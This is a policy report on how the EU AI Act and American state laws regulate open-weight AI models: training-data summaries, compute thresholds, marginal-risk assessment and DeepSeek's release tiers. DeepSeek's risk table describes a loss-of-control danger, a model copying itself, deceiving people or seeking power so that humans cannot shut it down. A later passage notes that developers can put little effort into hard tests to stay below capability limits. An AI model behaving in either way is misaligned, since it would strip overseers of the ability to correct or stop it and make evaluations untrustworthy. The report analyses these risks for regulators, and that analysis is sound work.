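| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data used for that medium | Names and links for every dataset above 180 billion tokens |
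| Data licensed from copyright owners | Whether it has such licences, and for which media | No |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a description | None |
| Web pages the provider collected | Its collecting software and how that behaves, the dates, the types of site, and the internet domains that supplied the most content | The 1,000 largest of its 40,000 domains |
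| Users' data | Whether it trained on conversations with its model or data from its other services, and which services | No |
| Text generated by AI | The name of each general-purpose model on the market that produced it; information about any other model | The name of the other company's model |
| Anything else | A description | Answers written by paid staff |

Small and medium-sized companies can list fewer domains. A large company has to list the top 10% of its domains by amount of content, which would be 4,000 here. A small or medium-sized one lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the third part of the form, the start-up describes how it respected opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content. The European Commission names child sexual abuse material and terrorist content in particular. This field is the part of the summary most relevant to safety, given how often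 people use modified open image models to produce abuse material. The Commission calls such removal "advisable" where the data are likely to contain illegal material, so the form requires providers to disclose their removal measures but not to take any.

A team that uses only public datasets, which include web archives such as Common Crawl, can give each dataset's name and a link instead of a list of domains. The owner of a small website then has to search the archive to see whether it contains her pages, and she still may not know which parts the team kept. Even so, the Commission is right to ask for less here, because anyone can inspect a public dataset.

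The start-up must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, on its website and wherever it distributes the weights. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check that the form is complete, but it won't investigate whether a particular book or photograph was in the data.

Filling in the form is probably a modest job for a team that kept good records. The harder work is tracking the size of each dataset after filtering and the amount of text from each domain during training. A team that starts this only after training may find it impossible. The Commission gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to publish a summary, and allows them to leave gaps if they explain them.

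### What providers have published so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for training summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them took effect and before the Commission could enforce it (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure but a different title. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

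They then graded the five documents against 242 separate checks, such as whether the provider's name and contact details were both included. Each check earned 0, 0.5 or 1, and the more important checks counted for more. The transparency score reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score reflects whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
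|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Teams much smaller than the leading AI companies can evidently do this work, and some do it well. Most of their mistakes were easy to fix. Hugging Face left out the field about the models that generated its synthetic data and put the answer in the next field, and SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for details that belonged in the form. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered a question about public data by saying that it obeys the law on personal information. However, Microsoft never called its document a public summary, so it may not have meant the document to fulfil the duty.

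The scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much it revealed. The Commission asks very little about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained only on such data, earned an A for usefulness with a short document. An outside reader also cannot tell from the form whether a list of datasets is complete. Five documents are too few to show how the average provider behaves, particularly since those who published early were probably the most willing to do so.

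In a much larger study, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They searched about 4.2 million cards (the items' documentation pages), a million discussions and more than 70 million descriptions of changes for the AI Act's name or number. Two people sorted the matches by hand and agreed on 96% of them.

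Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 cards that mention the Act, or 0.033%. Of these, 1,012 belong to models, which is about one model card in 2,000. Nearly all of these model cards (955) contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners say that they comply, and others say that compliance is the user's responsibility. The researchers conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible and contain little about how anyone complies.

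The low total is weak evidence of lawbreaking. Most of the two million model cards probably belong to small experiments or lightly altered copies whose owners have no duties under Article 53. A provider could also publish a complete training summary without naming the Act, and the search would miss it. The study excludes pages in other languages and models that users must apply to download. A better study would start with the models that qualify as general-purpose and check each one for a summary and a copyright policy.

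The study is more informative about how developers misunderstand the law. Nine model cards claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One owner argued that the model fell below the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations, but the Act sets no such threshold. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that other developers keep quiet because they think publishing on Hugging Face makes them exempt. It does not, because a model needs an open licence to qualify, and exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The study cites earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. The provider of a general-purpose model with no licence must produce the full set of documents, so stating an open licence could save it a good deal of paperwork.

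The study also offers a hint that the rules may reduce access to models. In one discussion, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said it had retired them partly in anticipation of the AI Act's requirements. It also wanted to tidy up its range of models, so the Act may not have been decisive. But one would expect the rules to lead to the withdrawal of old models in particular, because they earn little and there may be nobody who remembers exactly what went into them.

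Users do little to enforce the rules. Only 15 discussions alleged a breach of the Act, and one person started ten of them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would prefer the site to check automatically whether a model needs AI Act documents and to prompt its owner for any that are missing. This would suit small developers, since many seem unaware of the duty and one company could build the tool for everyone.

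### What downstream users are missing

Companies that build on open models have to rely on whatever documentation the provider chose to write. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85% stated a licence, 75.2% had some safety-specific content, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

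The figure for safety content probably understates the problem. Chae and colleagues counted keywords to see which dangers the cards covered, and their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentions the model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore count as discussing these risks. The same word also counts towards information security, which came out as the most common topic.

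The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety documentation a model had, a finding that doesn't depend much on exact counts. The amount depended instead on who made the model, with Meta and Google writing more and Alibaba's Qwen team writing less. Demand from users evidently does not produce good documentation, which is an argument for making some of it compulsory.

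Chae and colleagues describe two gaps in particular. First, safety sections contain general admissions, such as that a model may generate harmful content, but omit what the developer tested and when the safeguards failed. They call the second gap "hidden heritage". Many developers train their models on the outputs of other models, or use another model to grade the answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's behaviour and weaknesses. Someone who builds on the new model usually cannot tell where its behaviour came from.

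In the EU's training summary, a provider must already name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it used for training, including for alignment. The provider need not describe which behaviours its own model inherited, but a downstream company at least learns which other models to check for them. This is a good reason to keep the summary, even for people with no interest in copyright.

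The waiver also covers test records, so no baseline duty fills the gap in testing. Critics can fairly object that the waiver removes the information downstream companies need most. These companies can learn the model's architecture and input formats from the published files, but only the provider can tell them about the failures it has seen.

Defenders of the waiver reply that an open provider must already publish much of what the documents would have contained, and that a downstream company can test the weights for itself. The general public also loses less from the waiver than it might seem, because a closed provider gives its technical file only to the authorities and its other document only to companies that build on the model.

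The reply is convincing for a company with its own engineers. Tests on the company's own task are likely to be more useful to it than the developer's general results, and it would have to run them anyway if it fine-tuned the model. The reply is much less convincing for a small firm that downloads a model and puts it straight into a product. Such a firm may not know which tests to run, and a thousand such firms would be repeating work the developer had already done. The AI Office also has no file to request if an open model causes trouble.

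Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card". The developer would list the models that influenced its own, describe how it trained the model to refuse requests, and record what happened when testers asked for something harmful directly, through role-play or over several turns. The developer would also list what it had not tested. This last item seems especially useful for the little effort it takes, since a two-person team with no budget for testing can write "not tested" in a few seconds, and a user who reads that knows to be careful.

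The full card is long, however, with eight sections and dozens of boxes. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research on compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, which often impose costs without informing anyone. They answer that people who build on models are more expert than ordinary consumers. Many are, but their expertise is no help if developers write nothing of substance, and the stock phrases about the AI Act on Hugging Face suggest that many developers would do that. Developers would find it harder to use stock phrases if they had to give a short list of specific facts instead, such as the date of a test and the share of harmful requests that the model refused, though they could still choose flattering tests. Documentation also tends to get lost as people copy and alter a model, and a safety card would describe only the version that the developer released.

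Downstream companies have few ways to demand more from an open provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but a provider that benefits from the waiver can withhold documentation from them without committing a breach. They could complain only if the provider failed to meet a duty that still applies to it, such as publishing a training summary.

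Article 25(4) of the Council of the European Union's text may soon give some open providers more duties. From 2 December 2027, a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. The article exempts suppliers of openly licensed tools and components, but expressly not suppliers of general-purpose models. An open provider could therefore owe a maker of recruitment software much of the information that Article 53(2) excuses it from giving to everyone else. It is unclear how the two provisions fit together, and a provider with thousands of anonymous users cannot negotiate with each of them. It could publish a standard agreement with the weights, but nobody yet knows whether that would be enough. If it isn't, makers of high-risk systems will have a reason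 to choose a closed model from a company willing to sign.

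## Where heavier duties begin

An open provider in the EU can meet every baseline duty without finding out whether its model is dangerous. Heavier duties apply to models that a legislature thinks may be capable enough to be dangerous, and the legislature has to identify these models before anyone has tested them. The EU and three American states all rely on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. They set different thresholds, and the states also consider the developer's revenue. Setting the threshold too high does more harm with open-weight models than with hosted ones, because nobody can recall an open-weight model that was released untested.

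### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵

The European Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 51* page gives the actual condition as "high impact capabilities", for which compute is only evidence. Regulators evaluate these capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

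Under Article 52, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Freshfields points out that the notice may therefore be due before training ends, since a developer can usually foresee how much compute a run will take. Recital 112 of the Act supports early notice for open models in particular because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

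A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A developer whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model therefore has grounds to contest it, while a developer with a very capable model probably does not, even if it has few customers.

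The Act allows a provider to release its model before the Commission answers, but an open provider has good reason to settle the matter first. If it loses the argument after publication, it has to assess and reduce the risks of a model it can no longer change, whereas a closed provider can still add safeguards to its service.

### What crossing the line costs an open provider

A model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption completely, even if its licence is as permissive as DeepSeek R1's. Its provider has the same baseline duties as the provider of a closed model, plus those in Article 55. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarise the Article 55 duties as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, including by evaluating the model, protecting it against cyberattack and reporting serious incidents. The table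 shows how much each of these duties changes when the model is published.

| Article 55 duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | The provider can act on the results | The provider can still test, but cannot correct other people's copies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | It can filter data, retrain the model, or delay or cancel the release | It can issue warnings and newer versions |
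| Track and report serious incidents | It sees what happens in its own trials | It depends largely on what outsiders tell it |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | It can stop a thief from taking the weights | The weights are no longer secret |

An open provider can perform the most valuable duties on this list, and can do so when they do the most good. Even the security duty makes sense for a developer that plans to publish, because until testing is finished it may still decide to withhold the model, and theft of the weights would take that choice away. Once the weights are public, guarding them against theft achieves nothing, so requiring it would burden the provider without any benefit. The provider should still protect its download page, where an attacker could replace the genuine files with altered ones.

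Removing the exemption is defensible. The Act excuses open providers from paperwork because an open release is already fairly transparent, but that reason doesn't apply to misuse, which openness makes somewhat easier. The added duties are a real burden, though they fall on developers who could afford a very large training run.

### Estimating the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with the same rule of thumb that put the Lisbon start-up just above 10²³:

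compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the weights. When the network processes a token, each weight in use takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models leave most of their weights idle at any moment. In a "mixture of experts" model, the developer divides much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts its training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

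6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the EU's limit. Anyone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model on the wrong side of the line.

The Commission's guidelines also allow estimates based on hardware, which can be used to check the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the survey, training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. If that estimate is right, each chip averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is about a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a believable rate for a large training run.

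Kimi K3 is a harder case. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters as active, because the model uses 16 of its 896 main experts for each token. It gives no number of training tokens, so the formula has to run backwards:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 × 10¹² tokens

K3 therefore exceeds the EU's limit if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). With the same amount of data, K3's initial training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the limit.

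K3 very probably passes the threshold. Developers tend to train larger models on more data, and Recital 111 of the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a long later stage in which Moonshot trained nine specialised "teacher" models and combined their skills into one model. That stage alone could easily make up the missing 3%.

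If so, Moonshot must meet the full set of EU duties. It released K3 under its own Kimi K3 License, but the exemption is unavailable whether or not that licence is open enough. Offering the download for free doesn't remove these duties either. Freshfields notes that a company places a model on the EU market when it first offers it there in the course of business, even if it charges nothing, and that uploading the model to a public repository can be enough.

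The table applies the formula to four open-weight models. The last column uses California's limit of 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
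| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of models above the training threshold must still publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

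New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amendments replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires outside audits.

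| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
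| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. In California, it is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers mostly have to describe how they deal with that risk and then do what they described. In Illinois, an outside auditor will check each year whether they did, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a significant new obligation.

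The laws may have a wide reach. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the laws as a de facto national standard.

Publishing the weights does not reduce a developer's duties under California's SB 53. The law applies when a developer "deploys" a frontier model, which includes letting other people copy or modify it, and it has no exemption for open licences. New York and Illinois probably treat open release the same way, because their laws copy much of California's. An open provider can do nearly everything these laws require, because it can write a framework, publish test results and give an auditor access to its records without controlling the model after release. The exception is incident reporting,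 because the provider can report only the incidents it hears about.

For open models, the height of the limit matters more than any of this, because the same model can be subject to the EU's heaviest duties and to none of California's. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2 had, to reach California's limit of 10²⁶ operations in its initial training. Later training counts towards the total, but it would have to add an enormous amount to reach the limit. K3 is therefore probably not a frontier model under California law, although *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it only four to five months behind the best American models of its day.

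### Revenue as a second test

Revenue is easy to check, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor. The revenue test also protects universities and young companies from duties designed for the largest developers. Illinois counts the revenue of affiliates too, as MeriTalk notes, so a big company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

But a company's revenue has little to do with how capable its model is. Training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.5 million in chip time. At the same rates, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 30 times as much, or about $170 million. A start-up could raise that much from investors long before it had $500 million in sales. The problem is worse with open models because their developers give away what others charge for. A company could publish one of the most capable models in the world and earn so little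 from it that state law would not require a safety framework.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that generic thresholds based on the developer seem undesirable at present. California's legislature nevertheless added one to its compute test a few months later. This was a reasonable way to decide who pays for an audit, but it is a poor way to decide who has to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because the danger to the public does not depend on the developer's wealth.

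### How compute misjudges capability

A compute threshold works only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. It is a fair guide when the differences in compute are large. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations is almost certainly more capable than one of the same generation trained with 10²². Compute is a much less reliable guide for models near the threshold.

Sparse designs such as the mixture of experts are one reason training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did much better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in mathematics, programming and languages other than English, although Llama had 11 times as many active parameters. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that V3 used a tenth of Llama's compute. Llama's total was around 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the AI Act's presumption,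 which applies above 10²⁵, covers Llama but not the stronger V3.

Epoch AI estimates that new techniques and better data also cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of about three each year. If that rate held for three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 27. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ to match in 2026, which is close to the Commission's guide figure for any general-purpose model.

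Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, weakens the link further because it passes on abilities that took far more compute to create. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but if the stronger model belongs to another company, the compute that trained it apparently isn't included in the new model's total. scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of Chinese models' recent progress, but says nobody knows how much.

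The last weakness concerns what happens after training. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better with more time. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the main legal thresholds addresses this extra computation. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy computation while the model is in use among four ways to get frontier-level results from a model below the threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model.

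This gap is wider for open models. A company that hosts a model decides how long the model may reason and can charge or refuse customers who want more. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model on a problem for days, or make a thousand attempts and keep the best. The provider's pre-release tests therefore have to allow for more computation than an ordinary user would pay for.

### A fixed line in a growing field

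A fixed limit also catches more models every year because developers keep building bigger ones. The first notable model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, based mainly on trends in investment, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the number of notable models released each year. These projections are very uncertain. The 2027 figure would be about 10 if investment levelled off and about 80 if it boomed.

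The EU's limit is ten times lower, so models reach it sooner. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Act requires the Commission to amend the limit when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) put a review on the year's agenda, but the limit in the consolidated text of July 2026 is still 10²⁵.

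The compute limit ought to fall for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to give that help, it is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2023, and developers can now reach it with less compute. Raising the limit tenfold to match California would fit the Act, because the EU defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. It would also spare providers whose models are now well behind the frontier, even though those models are no safer than they were before others overtook them.

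Whether to raise or lower the limit depends on what the duties are for. A higher limit makes sense if they are meant for the newest and least understood abilities. If the concern is a fixed level of dangerous skill, the limit should follow tests of that skill, however advanced the leading models become. The danger also changes as defences improve, so a model that worried people in 2023 may matter less once everyone has a better one. Whether that has happened depends on the kind of harm, and a regulator cannot determine it from a count of training operations.

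### Why legislators still count operations

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) divides the literature into three camps. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are desirable if lawmakers design them well, Hooker considers them a poor guide to risk and would avoid them, and Bommasani and others would combine them with measures more closely tied to risk.

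The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers know the figure in advance, because they plan training runs months ahead to reserve the chips. The California report adds that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that the data centre's operator may be able to verify the figure. Benchmark scores are not available until the model exists, and incidents come later still. Knowing the figure early is especially important for open weights, because a measure available only after publication cannot be used to prevent it.

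A compute threshold also spares most developers any trouble. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends using one on the ground that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The projected number of models weakens that argument, but the start-up in Lisbon can still easily tell that training its 3-billion-parameter model took far less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

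*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute as the main trigger because it is objective and allows early intervention, but concedes that better algorithms will make it less reliable. It would let regulators revise the compute threshold quickly, using capability tests to decide where to set it. The California report is more sceptical and would use compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Both positions rely on some kind of test to show what a model can do.

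### Measuring capability or counting users

Regulating capability directly seems more sensible. If a model can give real help to someone attacking a power grid, its developer should have heavier duties, however little compute was used to train the model. But someone has to measure capability first, and the result depends a good deal on the choice of test.

scaling01 compared K3 with American models on two indexes and found different gaps. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday agent and programming tasks. It was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks and adjusts for the difficulty of each. At launch, Moonshot AI conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it published results on 35 benchmarks in which K3 was close to them and sometimes ahead. scaling01 points out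 that none of the 35 covered biology, chemistry or computer security.

A developer that wants to stay under a capability limit can also choose easy tests, or put little effort into hard ones. *Beyond Training* cites Carey's criticism that the AI Act already leaves too much of the work of defining risk to private companies. A regulator could address this by specifying the tests itself, but it would have to update them constantly as models improve.

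The number of users measures how many people a fault would affect. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists it among the criteria for designation, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. This works for a hosted service with accounts, but an open model has no registered users unless somebody requires registration. Its provider can count downloads, but one download might serve a whole hospital network, and a thousand might come from automated software that fetches the same file every night.

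User numbers are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone trying to make a weapon needs only one copy of a model. But a popular model that gives bad medical advice does more damage than an obscure one, so wide use is a sensible reason to require better documentation. California's report criticises compute as a measure because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. That criticism is fair for accidents and ordinary faults, but much less so for the catastrophic harms that the state laws are about.

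The most workable rule probably uses compute to determine which developers must test their models, and the test results to determine their other obligations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns against basing such a rule on a single use of compute, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and computation at use have both grown in importance alongside the initial training run. A legislature could therefore count the compute used in all training and set the threshold fairly low, provided the first round of tests is cheap. A high threshold would require it to assume that no model below the threshold is dangerous.

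The EU already has most of this structure, but it works better for exempting models above 10²⁵ FLOP than for catching capable models below it. The provider of a model above the threshold can present evidence that the heavier duties should not apply. A capable model below it comes under those duties only if the Commission finds that it has the necessary capabilities or designates it. A late decision can still help if the model is hosted. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that took no more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, the Commission may first learn of its capabilities from people who have already downloaded it.

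## Comparing a release with what is already available

Under a compute threshold, a developer has the same duties whether its model is the first of its kind or the hundredth. Legislators could instead scale the duties to marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. If a new model doesn't help anyone do new kinds of harm, withholding it protects nobody, so a duty to withhold it fails the first test of proportionality. If it is the first downloadable model with a dangerous capability, careful testing is very valuable even if the model cost little to train.

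### The marginal-risk framework

The idea entered the debate about open models largely through Stanford HAI's 2023 brief, whose lead author was Rishi Bommasani. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a key message of the brief is that people should judge open models relative to closed models or to older technologies. The choice of baseline matters because an open model that merely matches a closed one has no new abilities, but may still help someone whom the closed model's filters would have stopped.

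In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure, drawing on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. The table applies the steps to a made-up model that writes convincing scam emails.

| Step | What an assessor would look at in this case |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A criminal gang sends a company's staff personalised emails to steal their passwords |
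| 2. Describe the risk without open models | How many such emails gangs already send, and how often they succeed |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Spam filters, staff training, logins that need a second device |
| 4. Find evidence of marginal risk | A trial of whether the model's emails fool more people, or cost less, than the gangs' present ones |
| 5. Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Whether the same filters and logins also stop the new emails |
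| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Volunteers in a trial may be more careful than tired office workers |

Assessors who skip the steps on defences can easily overstate the danger. A model might write far better scam emails than a human and still add little risk if a stolen password is useless without the victim's phone. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement about misuse. They also found that research at the time was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

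The framework does not specify how much added risk is too much. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework defines the steps of an evaluation without setting exact criteria. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on all six answers and still disagree about the release. Developers have also made little use of the method. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

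The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach in July 2024, when it assessed the risks and benefits that models with widely available weights add compared with closed models and other technologies. President Biden had asked for advice on these models in his executive order on AI. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave the weights unrestricted for the moment, collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if the evidence justified it.

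Waiting for evidence is reasonable if the evidence arrives before the release it concerns. This is often possible because dangerous abilities tend to appear first in closed models. A government that tests closed models can see roughly what open models will be able to do some months later. But this approach works only if someone runs the tests and the government can act within those months.

### DeepSeek's tiers

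DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 sets conditions for release based on this comparison. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it is the first Chinese policy on frontier AI risk written specifically for open weights. The description below covers the 12-page summary as DeepSeek first posted it.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading closed models, which people can use only through their makers' services. It makes these comparisons separately in four domains. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model's overall benchmark ranking does not affect its classification.

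| Domain | What DeepSeek is concerned about |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks |
| Chemical and biological risks | Whether the model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying people who make major decisions |
| Loss of control | People no longer being able to steer, change or shut down the model reliably, for example because it copies itself, deceives them or seeks power |

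In each domain, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to do so. For an open release, the model's tendencies should count for less where the danger is deliberate misuse, because a user can train the model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

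The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers for each domain.

| Tier | How the model compares in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict use of safeguards, with preference for those that still work after release; tests without server-side safeguards, and consideration of a staged release; explicit approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
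| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

Even a model in L1 must be tested without server-side safeguards, and a model can pass the tests for use as a hosted service but fail them for open release.

A red line is an absolute limit on risk, and the safety margin is the distance between that limit and the risk that remains after all precautions. DeepSeek based its red lines on a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, there are five kinds of red line across the four domains, and each depends on where the model will run, who might cause the harm and what the model would enable them to do.

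If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. It may instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

It is sensible to use the comparison with other models to decide how much work DeepSeek has to do, and the red lines to decide whether it can publish. Most developers' models are weaker than the best open one, so most releases would still require little work under such a policy.

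### A model that leads in one domain

A hypothetical model is unremarkable overall but exceptionally good at breaking into computers. For simplicity, it is compared with one open and one closed reference model, using a test in each domain scored out of 100, where higher scores mean a greater ability to do harm. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgment and has no fixed numerical limits, so these figures only illustrate how the comparison works.

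| Domain | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
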